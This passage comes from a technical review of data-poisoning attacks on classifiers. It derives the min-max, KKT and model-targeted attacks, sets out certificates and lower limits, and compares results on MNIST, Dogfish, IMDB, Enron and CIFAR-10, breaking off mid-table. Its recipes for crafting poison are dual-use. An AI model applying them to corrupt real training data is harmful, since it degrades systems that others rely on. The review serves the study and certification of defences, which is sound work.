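$$M = \max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_w\left[C(w) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(x,y;w)\right], \qquad |D_p| = \varepsilon n.$$

The minimum over $w$ is there because the defender trains by minimising this same expression.

This removes the main difficulty of the bilevel problem. Let $V(D_p)$ be the inner minimum, the defender's loss after training. When a poisoned point $x_p$ moves, $V$ changes directly, through that point's own loss, and indirectly, through the change in $w_*$. But the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero at $w_*$, so the indirect effect vanishes to first order:

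$$\frac{dV}{dx_p} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial \ell(x_p,y_p;w_*)}{\partial x_p}.$$

This result, known in economics as the envelope theorem, means that the attacker needs neither the implicit derivative nor the inverse Hessian. The same cancellation occurs at a minimum of a network's loss, as long as moving the poisoned point slightly does not send training to a different minimum. The attack has a weakness, however, because the only loss in the formula is that of the poisoned point. The formula therefore gives the direction that makes this point harder to fit, regardless of the effect on predictions for clean data.

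### One computation, two outputs

Finding $M$ still means choosing all the poisoned points together while anticipating the defender's response. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the order of play. If the defender has to commit to $w$ first, the attacker's best reply is to put every poisoned point where the loss is highest. The loss is then

$$U(w) = C(w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(x,y;w),$$

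and $M \le \min_w U(w)$, because moving first never helps the defender. The attacker's problem has shrunk to a search for a single point. For a linear classifier this means minimising $y\,w\cdot x$ over the feasible set, once for each label. With more classes there are more labels to try, but nothing in the method changes, which is why the min-max attack is not limited to two classes.

The algorithm starts from $w = 0$ and repeats the following steps εn times:

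1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current $w$, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute $U(w)$ and keep the lowest value found so far, $U^*$.
3. Update $w$ with a gradient step that lowers $C(w)$ plus ε times the loss on the new point.

When the algorithm ends, the collected points are the attack, and $U^*$ is the certificate, an upper limit on $M$. The loss of a defender who retrains on the attack, $V(D_p)$, is a lower limit on $M$, since $M$ is the most that any attack could achieve. The algorithm can compute both limits.

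To see how far apart they can be, write $w_t$ for the model at round $t$, $z_t$ for the point added in that round, and $T = \varepsilon n$ for the number of rounds. Online learning theory measures a learner by its regret, which is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. Here the learner's loss in round $t$ is $C(w_t) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z_t;w_t)$, which equals $U(w_t)$ because $z_t$ is the worst point for $w_t$. Dividing the regret by $T$ gives

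$$\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(w_t) \;-\; \min_w\left[C(w) + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;w)\right].$$

Since $\varepsilon/T = 1/n$, the last term is the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together, minimised over $w$. That is $V(D_p)$. The average of the $U(w_t)$ is at least $U^*$, so

$$U^* - V(D_p) \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}.$$

Convexity enters this argument only through the regret. For convex losses, standard gradient methods guarantee an average regret that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the two limits meet as the dataset grows and the swap becomes exact. With few points, a gap can remain because the attacker cannot split the poison in arbitrary proportions. Non-convex losses have no such guarantee, and the gap may stay large however many points the attacker adds.

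### Digits, dogs and fish

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the method on SVMs protected by two filters. The sphere filter discards points too far from the average of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. In the first experiments, the defender was an "oracle" who knew the true class averages, so the poison could not shift the filters.

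Under these filters, both image datasets proved hard to poison. With ε = 30%, the certified upper limit on test error was 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. (A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss is also a limit on the error rate.) None of the tested attacks raised the error above 4%. The min-max attack did better than label flipping and gradient ascent on the test loss; gradient ascent seemed to get stuck in local optima. The training loss under the min-max attack matched the upper limit, as the theory predicts. Except at small ε, the SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly, so very little of the training loss came from the poisoned points.

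Text was easier to attack. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews, the attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% with ε = 3%, even against the oracle. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker more freedom to construct poisoned reviews that pass the filters. The gap between the attack and the certificate was wide, even though the loss was convex. The poisoned reviews had to have whole-number word counts. The attack met this requirement with a solution that was only approximately optimal, while the certificate ignored it.

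The image datasets were more vulnerable when the defender had to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. At ε = 30%, test error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker could shift the averages, rotate the slab, and then place poison in regions the original filter would have excluded. For ε up to 5%, the MNIST-1-7 training loss stayed at or below 0.12, so small attacks still did little harm.

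Against this defender, the attack is no longer guaranteed to match the certificate. A mixture of two permitted sets of poison may not be permitted, because each set shifts the filter differently. The swap therefore requires the attacker's set of options to be convex, as well as the loss to be convex in $w$. An SVM with a realistic filter can fail the first requirement.

### What survives without convexity

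For a neural network, part of the argument still holds. Fix any parameters $w_0$, such as those of a model trained on clean data. Whatever poison the attacker adds, the best-fitting model does at least as well on the combined data as $w_0$ does, and no poisoned point costs $w_0$ more than the worst feasible one. So

$$V(D_p) \;\le\; C(w_0) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(x,y;w_0) \;\le\; U(w_0).$$

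This is true for every $D_p$, so $M \le U(w_0)$. The general rule, weak duality, is that "max min" is never more than "min max", whatever the shape of the loss.

This is compatible with the warning from Steinhardt and colleagues that their upper bound fails for non-convex losses, because $M$ assumes the defender finds the global minimum. A defender training a network may reach a worse minimum, with a training loss above $M$ and possibly above $U(w_0)$. One who starts from $w_0$ and takes only steps that lower the training loss would stay within $U(w_0)$, but one who retrains from random parameters might not.

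Computing $U(w_0)$ is also harder for a network than for a linear classifier, where finding the worst-fitted point is manageable. A network's loss is non-convex in the input too, so a gradient search may stop at a point that is not the worst. The computed value could then be too low, which would make it useless as a certificate.

Nothing now ensures that the points the attack collects come close to $M$. In the opening section's example, the loss is $(w-x)^2$ and the defender may choose only $w = -1$ or $w = +1$. Suppose the attacker's copy of the model starts at $+1$ and small updates never move it to $-1$. The worst-fitted point is then $x = -1$ in every round, so all the poison is placed there. A defender who retrains from scratch can choose $w = -1$ and have a loss of 0. An even split of the poison would have forced a loss of 2, the highest an attack can force here and half the upper limit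 of 4.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate does not strictly require convexity, though obtaining one without it takes a lot of computation. The paper formulates the whole process, from the changes to the data through every gradient step to the final test, as one optimisation problem with continuous and binary variables. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack, and the solver's bound on the best possible solution is a certificate. The method does not assume that training reaches a global minimum, because the problem contains the actual training steps for a fixed starting point and data order.

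The formulation covers neural networks, but the experiments use only single-layer linear models and at most 320 training examples. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that an attack was optimal only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With more flips, it gave a valid but inexact limit. The attacker in this formulation replaces or alters existing examples, whereas the min-max attacker adds new ones.

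### High training loss in the wrong place

Even if the attacker could solve the max-min problem exactly for a neural network, the attack might do no harm, because the training loss includes the loss on the poison. The attacker can raise the total loss by adding points that the model never learns to fit, while the model's loss on clean data stays low.

An extreme case is a model that memorises, learning a separate probability for each input without generalising from one input to another. Suppose it has learned a clean image with label $+1$ and has a loss near zero on it. The attacker adds a copy with label $-1$. If the model assigns probability $p$ to $+1$, the two examples together contribute

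$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = \frac12$, where it equals $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. The attacker has added 1.39 to the summed training loss, but the model has become unsure about only one image. Its predictions on all other inputs are the same as before.

With 60,000 clean images and ε = 3%, the attacker can do this to 1,800 of them and add about 2,500 to the summed loss, or 0.042 per clean image. Spreading the flips across images is the best strategy against this model, since 1,800 contradictory copies of a single image would add only about 8.5. Even the best attack does not change the predictions on new images. Half of the added loss is on the clean copies, so the clean training loss rises but the test loss does not. Memorisation therefore breaks the first premise of the argument and makes the second one loose.

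A linear classifier cannot isolate a contradiction in this way, because it uses the same weights for every prediction. Changing those weights to fit a poisoned point also changes its predictions on clean points. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes.

The fault also occurs in convex models when ε is small. Koh and colleagues point out that if no model fits both the clean and the poisoned data, the defender minimises the total loss by fitting the much larger clean set and accepting a high loss on the poison. Poison with a high loss is also easy to detect. On the Enron spam data, the original min-max attack, even with some improvements, raised test error only from 3% to 10% against a filter that discards badly fitted points. Their improved version of the attack requires the poison to have low loss under a harmful model chosen in advance.

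Another of their experiments supports the idea that rigidity helps the attacker. They varied the SVM's regularisation strength by a factor of 100 while the attacker assumed a fixed value. Against the sphere filter, test error generally rose with stronger regularisation, which makes it harder for the model to fit both the poison and the clean data. This suggests that the attacks were not exploiting overfitting. It also suggests that a flexible network would be a poor target, although the experiment involved only linear models.

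### The zero-sum test on MNIST

Lu and colleagues ran their attack, TGDA (total gradient descent ascent), on all ten MNIST digits at ε = 3%, once with validation loss as the attacker's objective and once with training loss. With validation loss, accuracy dropped by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. With training loss, the drops were 0.02, −0.03 and −0.42, so the poison made both networks slightly more accurate.

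For the fully connected network, the change is three test images out of 10,000, which is probably noise. The convolutional network's error rate, however, fell from 0.87% to 0.45%. This may be because TGDA alters images but leaves their labels correct, so using it to maximise training loss produces difficult examples that may be useful training data.

The accuracies for the two networks are identical to those in the paper's main comparison for the min-max attack. In that comparison, Lu and colleagues ran the existing min-max code, which generates points one at a time and can give them wrong labels. Two such different procedures are very unlikely to produce the same accuracies on both networks, so the results may not be separate evidence.

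On logistic regression, the min-max code caused a drop of 2.55 points and zero-sum TGDA a drop of 0.02, although both maximise training loss. Because logistic regression is convex, replacing test loss with training loss is legitimate, and the min-max attack worked about as well as any other. The near-zero result for TGDA may therefore reflect its fixed labels or its solver rather than the objective. For neural networks, the ablation is consistent with the argument about misplaced loss, but it is weak evidence that the objective alone is responsible.

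### When no clean data remain

The same objective can do severe damage if the attacker may alter the whole training set. Lu and colleagues also used a zero-sum version of TGDA to make "unlearnable examples" by perturbing some or all of the CIFAR-10 training images. They compared it with the error-minimising noise that *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18, a standard image network.

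| Share of training images perturbed | Error-minimising noise | Zero-sum TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.22 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.80 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 91.85 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 85.77 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 16.65 |

With zero-sum TGDA, perturbing the last fifth of the images cuts accuracy from 85.77% to 16.65%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Huang and colleagues choose noise that minimizes the training loss, leaving the network almost nothing to learn from the image itself, while zero-sum TGDA makes the training loss high. Yet both methods produce nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the level of the training loss matters less than whether the network is ever trained on ordinary images.

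Raising the loss does not automatically ruin a network, even when the attacker perturbs every image. Huang and colleagues found that error-maximising noise, computed separately for each image and too faint to see, did not stop a network from learning. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), later work succeeded with such noise by using 250 optimisation steps instead of 20. The task is easier for zero-sum TGDA because it places no explicit limit on how much an image may change.

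To find out what the remaining clean images contribute, researchers train a second network on those images alone. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that adding perturbed images to the clean ones generally raises accuracy slightly. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) finds that, with its own method, accuracy is close with and without the perturbed images at most mixing ratios. The network appears to learn mainly from the clean images, with little help or harm from the perturbed ones. Simply deleting 80% of the training images would therefore probably produce most of the fall from 94.95% to 85.77%.

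A small clean part is enough because of its effect on the training loss. Suppose the network predicts the labels of perturbed images from some feature of the perturbation. Clean images lack that feature, so their loss stays high, and training keeps moving the parameters towards features that work on ordinary images. This doesn't happen when every training image is perturbed.

The effect can be confined to a single class. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* perturbs all the training images of birds in CIFAR-10 and leaves the other nine classes clean. Accuracy on birds falls to nearly zero, while the other classes are largely unaffected.

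An attacker who can only add data would need four poisoned images for every clean one (ε = 4) just to poison 80% of the final training set. Lu and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set intact and added images with error-minimising noise equal to 3% of its size (ε = 3%). Accuracy dropped by 0.44 points for a small convolutional network and by 0.19 for ResNet-18, about the same as with label flips.

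Non-convexity alone cannot explain this resistance. Liu and colleagues computed their perturbations using only a linear classifier, whose training is convex, in less than a minute on one GPU. When they perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other network designs did almost as badly. Poison made with a convex model can evidently carry over to neural networks, as long as no clean data remain.

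## Attacks that aim at a chosen model: KKT, improved min-max and model-targeted

An attacker who maximises training loss has little control over which model results, and a flexible model may have the added loss only on the poisoned points. In three other attacks, the attacker first chooses a harmful model and then looks for data that would make training produce it. That model's parameters are called the target parameters, $w_{\text{tar}}$. Koh and colleagues, who call them decoy parameters, developed KKT and an improved version of min-max. Suya and colleagues developed the third attack, the model-targeted attack.

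Fixing the target removes the hardest part of the bilevel problem. The attacker can measure the validation loss of a known model directly, and no longer has to work out how that loss changes as the poison moves. What remains is to find poisoned data for which

$$w_{\text{tar}} \in \arg\min_w L(D_c\cup D_p,\,w).$$

This helps only if the attacker can easily check the condition and a small amount of poison can reach some harmful model.

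### Choosing the target

A useful target does badly on test data but fairly well on the clean training data. If its clean training loss is too high, another model will fit the combined data better and the defender will learn that one instead.

Koh and colleagues get their target models by flipping labels. They train a model $w_c$ on the clean data, take the test examples on which its loss exceeds a threshold, flip their labels, and add several copies of each to the training set. Training on this mixture gives $w_{\text{tar}}$. The flipped examples, $D_f$, are used only to produce $w_{\text{tar}}$ and are not part of the attack.

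Since $w_{\text{tar}}$ minimises the loss on the mixture, its total there is no higher than that of $w_c$. Dropping the loss of $w_{\text{tar}}$ on the flipped examples, which cannot be negative, leaves

$$L(D_c,w_{\text{tar}}) \;\le\; L(D_c,w_c) + \frac{|D_f|}{|D_c|}\,L(D_f,w_c).$$

The last term is small when there are few flipped examples and the clean model already leans towards the wrong labels, which is why the attack picks examples with a high loss. (In the description of the experiments, the threshold applies to the loss of the flipped labels instead. That would exclude the most suitable examples, so it is unclear which rule produced the published targets.) This step does not need convexity and works for any training run that ends with a total loss no higher than that of $w_c$.

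On the Enron spam data, Koh and colleagues combined nine values for the number of copies with eleven thresholds to get 99 candidate targets. They discarded a candidate if another had both a higher test error and a lower training loss. They then ran the attack on each of the remaining 48 and kept the best result.

### Making the gradients cancel

If the loss is differentiable and strictly convex, training ends at $w_{\text{tar}}$ exactly when the gradient there is zero:

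$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla_w\,\ell(x,y;w_{\text{tar}}) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_w\,\ell(x,y;w_{\text{tar}}) \;=\; 0.$$

The first sum does not involve the poison, so the attacker computes it once. The KKT attack then searches for poisoned points whose gradients cancel it. Writing $g$ for the first sum divided by the number of clean points $n$, with regularisation included, the attacker solves

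$$\min_{D_p}\;\Big\|\,g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_w\,\ell(x,y;w_{\text{tar}})\Big\|^2 .$$

A result of zero means that the poison makes the target stationary. The search involves no retraining and no inverse Hessian.

For an SVM the problem becomes simpler still, because the gradient of the hinge loss on an example inside the margin is just $-yx$. Suppose that the attacker uses copies of one positive point $x_+$ and one negative point $x_-$, in fractions $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ that add up to ε. The problem is then

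$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\;\big\|\,g - \varepsilon_+x_+ + \varepsilon_-x_-\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{\text{tar}}\cdot x_+\le 1,\;\; -w_{\text{tar}}\cdot x_-\le 1,$$

and both points must also pass the defender's filters. The two inequalities keep the points on or inside the margin, because a point beyond it has no gradient to contribute. With the fractions fixed and a convex set of allowed points, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Koh and colleagues therefore try a grid of fractions. At ε = 3% they use seven splits, from all positive to all negative in steps of half a percentage point, and keep the one that gives the highest test error.

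One point per class is enough because SVM gradients can be averaged. If an attack has $m$ positive points inside the margin, their gradients add up to minus the sum of the points, and $m$ copies of the average point give the same total. The average passes the filters if the allowed region is convex, and it stays inside the margin because an average of scores below 1 is also below 1. A point exactly on the margin may contribute only part of its gradient, so the number of copies can be fractional. In logistic regression, each gradient has a weight that depends on the point, so the proof uses a weighted average and shows that the attacker needs no extra copies. Because the training objective is strictly convex, any dataset that makes the total gradient zero at $w_{\text{tar}}$ produces $w_{\text{tar}}$.

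At ε = 3%, KKT raised the test error on Enron to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for the influence attack. The influence attack did better in the earlier experiment because the attacker there kept updating the filters as the poison shifted them. KKT reached 17% error in 27 seconds, over 600 times faster than the influence attack. It was also fast enough to run on the IMDB film reviews, where it raised the error from 12% to 27.8%.

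Koh and colleagues found that successful attacks often did not reach their target models, and that aiming for a very harmful model and falling short could do more damage than reaching a milder one exactly. The gradient therefore does not have to reach zero for the attack to work, at least on a convex model, where getting closer to the target usually means more harm.

### Poison that the target fits

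The improved min-max attack uses the same targets to correct the weakness of the original. In each round the attacker still adds the point with the highest loss under the current model, but considers only points whose loss under $w_{\text{tar}}$ is at most 0.25. This guarantees that at least one model, the harmful target, fits the poison.

Whether the defender moves there depends on a trade-off. Let $C(w)$ be the average clean training loss, as before, and $P(w)$ the average loss on the poison. The target beats the clean model on the combined data only if

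$$P(w_c) - P(w_{\text{tar}}) \;>\; \frac{C(w_{\text{tar}}) - C(w_c)}{\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 3%, for example, a target whose clean loss is 0.3 higher than the clean model's requires poison on which the clean model's loss is at least 10 higher than the target's. A linear model can have losses this large on points far on the wrong side of its decision boundary, though filters limit how far away a point can be.

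The improved min-max attack raised the error to 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB, slightly more than KKT did. Its first Enron target took 28 minutes to process and already gave an error of 23.0%. Like the original, the attack handles more than two classes. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error of a linear SVM from 7.5% to 13.7% at ε = 3%, against a filter that removes badly fitted points. It also runs on neural networks, but Lu and colleagues found that it did little harm to them.

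### Adding one point at a time

KKT has to know the number of poisoned points before it starts. The model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues instead builds the poison gradually and can stop at any size. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a model $w_t$ on the clean data and the poison collected so far.
2. Find the example $z_t$, an input with a label, that maximises $\ell(z;w_t) - \ell(z;w_{\text{tar}})$.
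3. Add $z_t$ to the poison.

The chosen example is the one that gives the defender the strongest reason to prefer the target to the current model. The loss difference on that example also measures how far the attack still has to go. Write

$$\Delta(w) = \max_z\,\big[\ell(z;w) - \ell(z;w_{\text{tar}})\big].$$

If $\Delta(w)$ is close to zero, the model $w$ fits every possible example almost as well as the target does, including those the target gets wrong in the attacker's favour.

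The convergence proof treats the repeated training as online learning. The learner's first loss is the total loss on the clean data, and each later loss is the loss on one poisoned point. In every round the learner plays the model that would have done best so far, a strategy called "follow the leader", which is the same as retraining from scratch. Its regret against the best fixed model is at least its regret against $w_{\text{tar}}$. Folding regularisation into the losses, this gives

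$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(w_t) \;\le\; \text{Regret}(T) + n\big[C(w_{\text{tar}}) - C(w_c)\big].$$

Dividing by $T$ bounds the average distance, and at least one round must do as well as the average. (The published theorem measures distance without the regularisation term, which adds a constant factor.)

This proof, like the min-max one, uses convexity to bound the regret. If the loss is convex with bounded slope and the regulariser is strongly convex (its curvature is above some positive minimum in every direction), the regret grows only like $\log T$, so the distance to the target shrinks like $\log T/T$. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, $1/\sqrt{T}$, but its analysis supports the faster one. Both rates apply as the attacker adds more and more poison to a fixed clean set. If the poison fraction $\varepsilon$ is fixed instead, so that $T = \varepsilon n$, the second term on the right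 becomes $[C(w_{\text{tar}}) - C(w_c)]/\varepsilon$ after the division, and a larger dataset does not make it smaller.

Suya and colleagues compared the attack with KKT on the same targets and numbers of poisoned points, without filters. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the most harmful targets they tried, which had error rates of roughly 15% on MNIST-1-7 and 30% on Dogfish.

| Model and data | Poisoned points | ε | Clean data only | KKT | Model-targeted |
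|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST-1-7 | 6,192 | 48% | 98.9 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| SVM, Dogfish | 169 | 9% | 98.5 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST-1-7 | 3,907 | 30% | 99.1 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 181 | 10% | 98.5 | 99.5 | 72.5 |

On SVMs the two attacks are about equally effective. On logistic regression KKT almost completely fails, and on Dogfish the poisoned model is more accurate than the clean one. The two-point theorem guarantees that a suitable pair of points exists for logistic regression, but the attacker still has to find it. The logistic gradient is not linear in the poisoned input, so the KKT search is no longer convex even though the training problem is.

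Koh and colleagues list three drawbacks of the KKT attack. The first is that it needs the attacker's search to be convex, which is a stronger condition than a convex training loss. The second is that the method for generating targets ignores the defender's filters, so the targets may be unreachable. The third is that the grid search quickly becomes infeasible with many classes. The model-targeted attack's search is also non-convex for logistic regression, because the difference of two logistic losses is not concave, but gradient search with random restarts found good enough points.

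The choice of target also strongly affects the attack. Suya and colleagues improved the label-flip method by repeatedly updating the model used to find high-loss examples as flips accumulate. For a target with about 15% error on MNIST-1-7, this lowered the total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642 and cut the number of poisoned points needed from 6,762 to 3,206. With the improved target, the attack reduced an SVM's accuracy to 96.2% at ε = 5% and 84.3% at ε = 30%. The original min-max attack, without its constraints for evading filters, reduced it to 97.0% and 92.9%.

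### A lower limit on the number of points

The same loss differences show when a target is out of reach. If training on the combined data really does produce $w_{\text{tar}}$, no other model can have a lower total loss. So for every $w$,

$$n\big[C(w_{\text{tar}}) - C(w)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{z\in D_p}\big[\ell(z;w) - \ell(z;w_{\text{tar}})\big] \;\le\; |D_p|\,\Delta(w).$$

The left side is the target's disadvantage on the clean data, and the poison has to make up for it. No single point can contribute more than $\Delta(w)$, which gives

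$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{n\,[C(w_{\text{tar}}) - C(w)]}{\Delta(w)}.$$

Any $w$ with a positive $\Delta(w)$ gives a valid limit, and the attacker can take the highest limit over the models trained during the attack. For the SVM results in the table, the attack used 6,192 points on MNIST-1-7 and 169 on Dogfish, while the limits for reproducing the models it induced were about 4,904 and 83. Suya and colleagues give no limits for logistic regression, where their search might miss the largest loss difference. That would make the denominator too small and the limit too high.

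This argument assumes only that training finds the global minimum, not that the loss is convex. That assumption is realistic for a convex loss but not for a neural network's loss.

### Zero gradient, wrong place

KKT assumes that training ends at a point exactly when the gradient there is zero, which can fail even for a model with one weight. Suppose a model outputs $w^2$ for every input, and every clean example has the label 1. With squared error, the clean loss is $(w^2-1)^2$, and its gradient, $4w(w^2-1)$, is zero at −1, 0 and 1. If an attacker targets $w = 0$, the KKT condition holds without any poison. But $w = 0$ is a local maximum of the loss, so gradient descent from any other nearby point ends at 1 or −1.

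The KKT search cannot detect the problem. A poisoned example with label $v$ has the gradient $4w(w^2-v)$, which is also zero at $w=0$ for every $v$. Any poison therefore gets a perfect score, including poison that changes nothing.

Now suppose that the attacker may use labels as low as −1 and adds $m$ examples with that label to the $n$ clean ones. The total loss is

$$n(w^2-1)^2 + m(w^2+1)^2,$$

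and while $m$ is smaller than $n$ its minima lie at $w^2 = (n-m)/(n+m)$. They reach the target only at $m = n$, or ε = 1. The lower limit from the model-targeted attack gives the right answer here. Comparing the target with a model of weight $w$ gives $n(2-w^2)/(2+w^2)$ points, which approaches $n$ as $w$ shrinks. So the KKT condition suggests that the attack needs no poison, while the loss comparison shows that it needs as much poison as clean data.

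The loss comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a loss has a deep valley on the right and a shallower one on the left, and the target is at the bottom of the shallower one. By the formula, the attacker needs some poison, because the target is not the global minimum. But a defender whose training starts on the left will reach the target without any poison, while one whose training starts on the right may never reach it, even after the attacker has added enough poison to make it the lowest point. Checking the curvature at the target would rule out humps and saddles, but the attacker still would not know which valley the defender will end up in.

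Koh and colleagues acknowledge that all their attacks assume both the attacker and the defender can find the global minimum. They warn that poison that works on a network trained with one random seed might fail with another.

Large networks raise a separate difficulty, even if training finds the global minimum. If a network can fit all the clean and poisoned examples, the lowest total loss is close to zero, and any model that reaches it also has a clean training loss close to zero. A target model with a noticeably higher clean training loss cannot be the global minimum, so the attacker would need a target that fits the clean training images but still fails on the test images. Strong regularisation, or poison that repeats clean images with contradictory labels, would prevent a perfect fit, but ordinary poison might not.

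### The model-targeted attack on a small network

Suya and colleagues tried their attack on a fully connected three-layer network, although their proofs do not apply to it. They aimed only to make the network misclassify the ones in MNIST-1-7 as sevens, which is a narrower goal than that of an indiscriminate attack. Even simple label flipping gave very different results when only the initial weights changed. To remove this variation, they trained on the whole dataset at once instead of in batches and used the same initial weights for the target model and for every retraining.

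Even so, the direct version of the attack failed. Poison amounting to 55% of the clean data lowered accuracy on the ones by less than 2 percentage points, although the largest loss difference found by the search appeared to converge. Suya and colleagues say they do not understand why the attack failed, but suspect a mismatch between the attacker's goal and the loss.

It seems at least as likely that the search failed. The target was supposed to label images of ones as sevens, so it should have had a low loss on a one labelled "7". The trained network still recognised nearly all the ones, so it must have had a high loss on the same example. The true $\Delta(w_t)$ was therefore probably still large, and the gradient search over all possible inputs missed it.

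Suya and colleagues' repair, which fits this explanation, was to restrict the search to a fixed set of real images with wrong labels and check every one. The attack then beat random label flipping by a wide margin if the attacker knew the defender's initial weights. If the attacker did not, results varied a lot between runs but were still better than label flipping. The attack remained erratic on convolutional networks.

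This experiment is modest evidence that choosing points by loss difference can work without convexity. It does not show that the attack can lower a network's accuracy across all classes. The attack also had to give up choosing inputs freely, which is what makes poison so efficient against linear models.

Retraining adds to the difficulty. At ε = 3% on the full MNIST training set, the attack adds 1,800 points and so trains 1,800 models. If each run took ten minutes, training would take 300 hours. Adding several copies of each chosen point reduces this time, and on the small network, adding ten copies at a time cut it by nearly 90% with similar success. Suya and colleagues also suggest replacing full retraining with online gradient steps, but the guarantee that these perform as well in the long run comes from the theory of convex online learning.

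### From seven splits to 5,005

KKT's restriction to two classes comes mainly from its grid search. Dividing 3% into six steps of half a percentage point between two classes gives seven splits. Dividing the same six steps among ten classes gives

$$\binom{15}{9} = 5{,}005.$$

Even that assumes one poisoned point per class. In a multi-class SVM, the gradient of an example depends on both its label and the wrong class with the highest score. Koh and colleagues prove that $k(k-1)$ distinct points are enough for $k$ classes, or 90 for ten classes. There are about 869 million ways to distribute the six steps among 90 points, and the attacker has to repeat the search for each candidate target.

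Koh and colleagues say that gradient descent on the class shares could still be effective, but they call this extension non-trivial and leave it for later work. For an SVM, a simpler way is to replace each point by its product with its fraction, $u_+ = \varepsilon_+x_+$ and $u_- = \varepsilon_-x_-$. The quantity to minimise becomes $\|g - u_+ + u_-\|^2$, and the margin condition on the positive point becomes $w_{\text{tar}}\cdot u_+\le\varepsilon_+$. A filter that requires $\|x_+-\mu\|\le r$ becomes $\|u_+-\varepsilon_+\mu\|\le\varepsilon_+r$. All of these are convex in the scaled points and fractions together, so a single run of the solver can choose both, without trying a large number of combinations. It would find the split that best matches the target, whereas the grid selects the split with the highest test error.

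This shortcut and the two-point argument both fail for neural networks, because a network's gradients are not linear in the input. The average of two images' gradients is generally not the gradient of any image, so an attacker may need many distinct points. The attacker can still use gradient descent on the poison and the class shares, and Gradient Canceling, the generalised KKT attack, works similarly.

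### Where would a network's target come from?

All three attacks also need harmful models to target, and for SVMs, flipping labels can produce them. Suya and colleagues report that label flipping needed 10,825 poisoned points (ε = 83%) to raise an SVM's error on MNIST-1-7 to 15%. That is far too many for a realistic attack, but the resulting model can serve as a target, and the model-targeted attack reached a similar error with 6,192 points.

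Lu and colleagues tested whether flips would do the same for neural networks on all ten MNIST digits. At ε = 100%, with as many flipped examples as clean ones, accuracy dropped by 0.1 percentage points on a fully connected network and 0.07 on a convolutional one. They conclude that target parameters are hard to obtain for networks, and that a target found this way is not guaranteed to solve the attacker's original problem.

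The result may depend on which wrong labels the flips assign. In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues replace the label $y$ with $10-y$, so every flipped 1 becomes a 9. If they had applied that rule to the whole training set at ε = 100%, each 1 would appear once as a 1 and once as a 9, and each 9 likewise. The network would have no basis for choosing between the two labels, and accuracy should have fallen by tens of points. The drops were tiny, which suggests that the test spread the wrong labels over many classes. The correct label would then remain by far the most common for each kind of image, and the network could still learn it. With only two classes, every flipped point in a class gets the same wrong label, which may partly explain why flips work better against a binary SVM.

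An attacker could therefore probably obtain a harmful network by flipping labels consistently, but reaching it with a small amount of poison would be harder. A network that splits its probability evenly between the right label and one wrong label has a loss of about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on each clean example. At ε = 3%, by the trade-off given earlier, the clean network's average loss on the poison would have to exceed the target's by about 23. The clean network would have to give the poisoned labels a probability of around one in ten billion.

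## What the adapted attacks did to neural networks, and how long they took

Attacks designed for convex models should be weaker against a neural network, but the mathematics does not determine how much weaker. Lu and colleagues made the main measurement by running five attacks against the same three models.

### Five attacks on all ten digits

Lu and colleagues tested the attacks on the full ten-class MNIST dataset at ε = 3%. The models were logistic regression, a three-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The attacker knew the model and the training data but not the test images. For the attack, they split the clean images into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation, so 3% means 1,260 poisoned images (or 1,800 if they took the percentage of all 60,000). They then trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned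 images, with the same settings as for the clean baseline.

Lu and colleagues modified min-max and improved min-max, which came from work on SVMs, to run on neural networks. Label flipping works on any model, as does back-gradient, a 2017 attack that differentiates through part of the defender's training. The last attack, TGDA, is Lu and colleagues' own. It uses the same inverse-Hessian formula as the influence attack but trains a separate network to turn clean images into poisoned ones.

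The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points, with the hours each attack took in brackets. The last column is the hours for the convolutional network divided by the hours for logistic regression.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Growth in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) | – |
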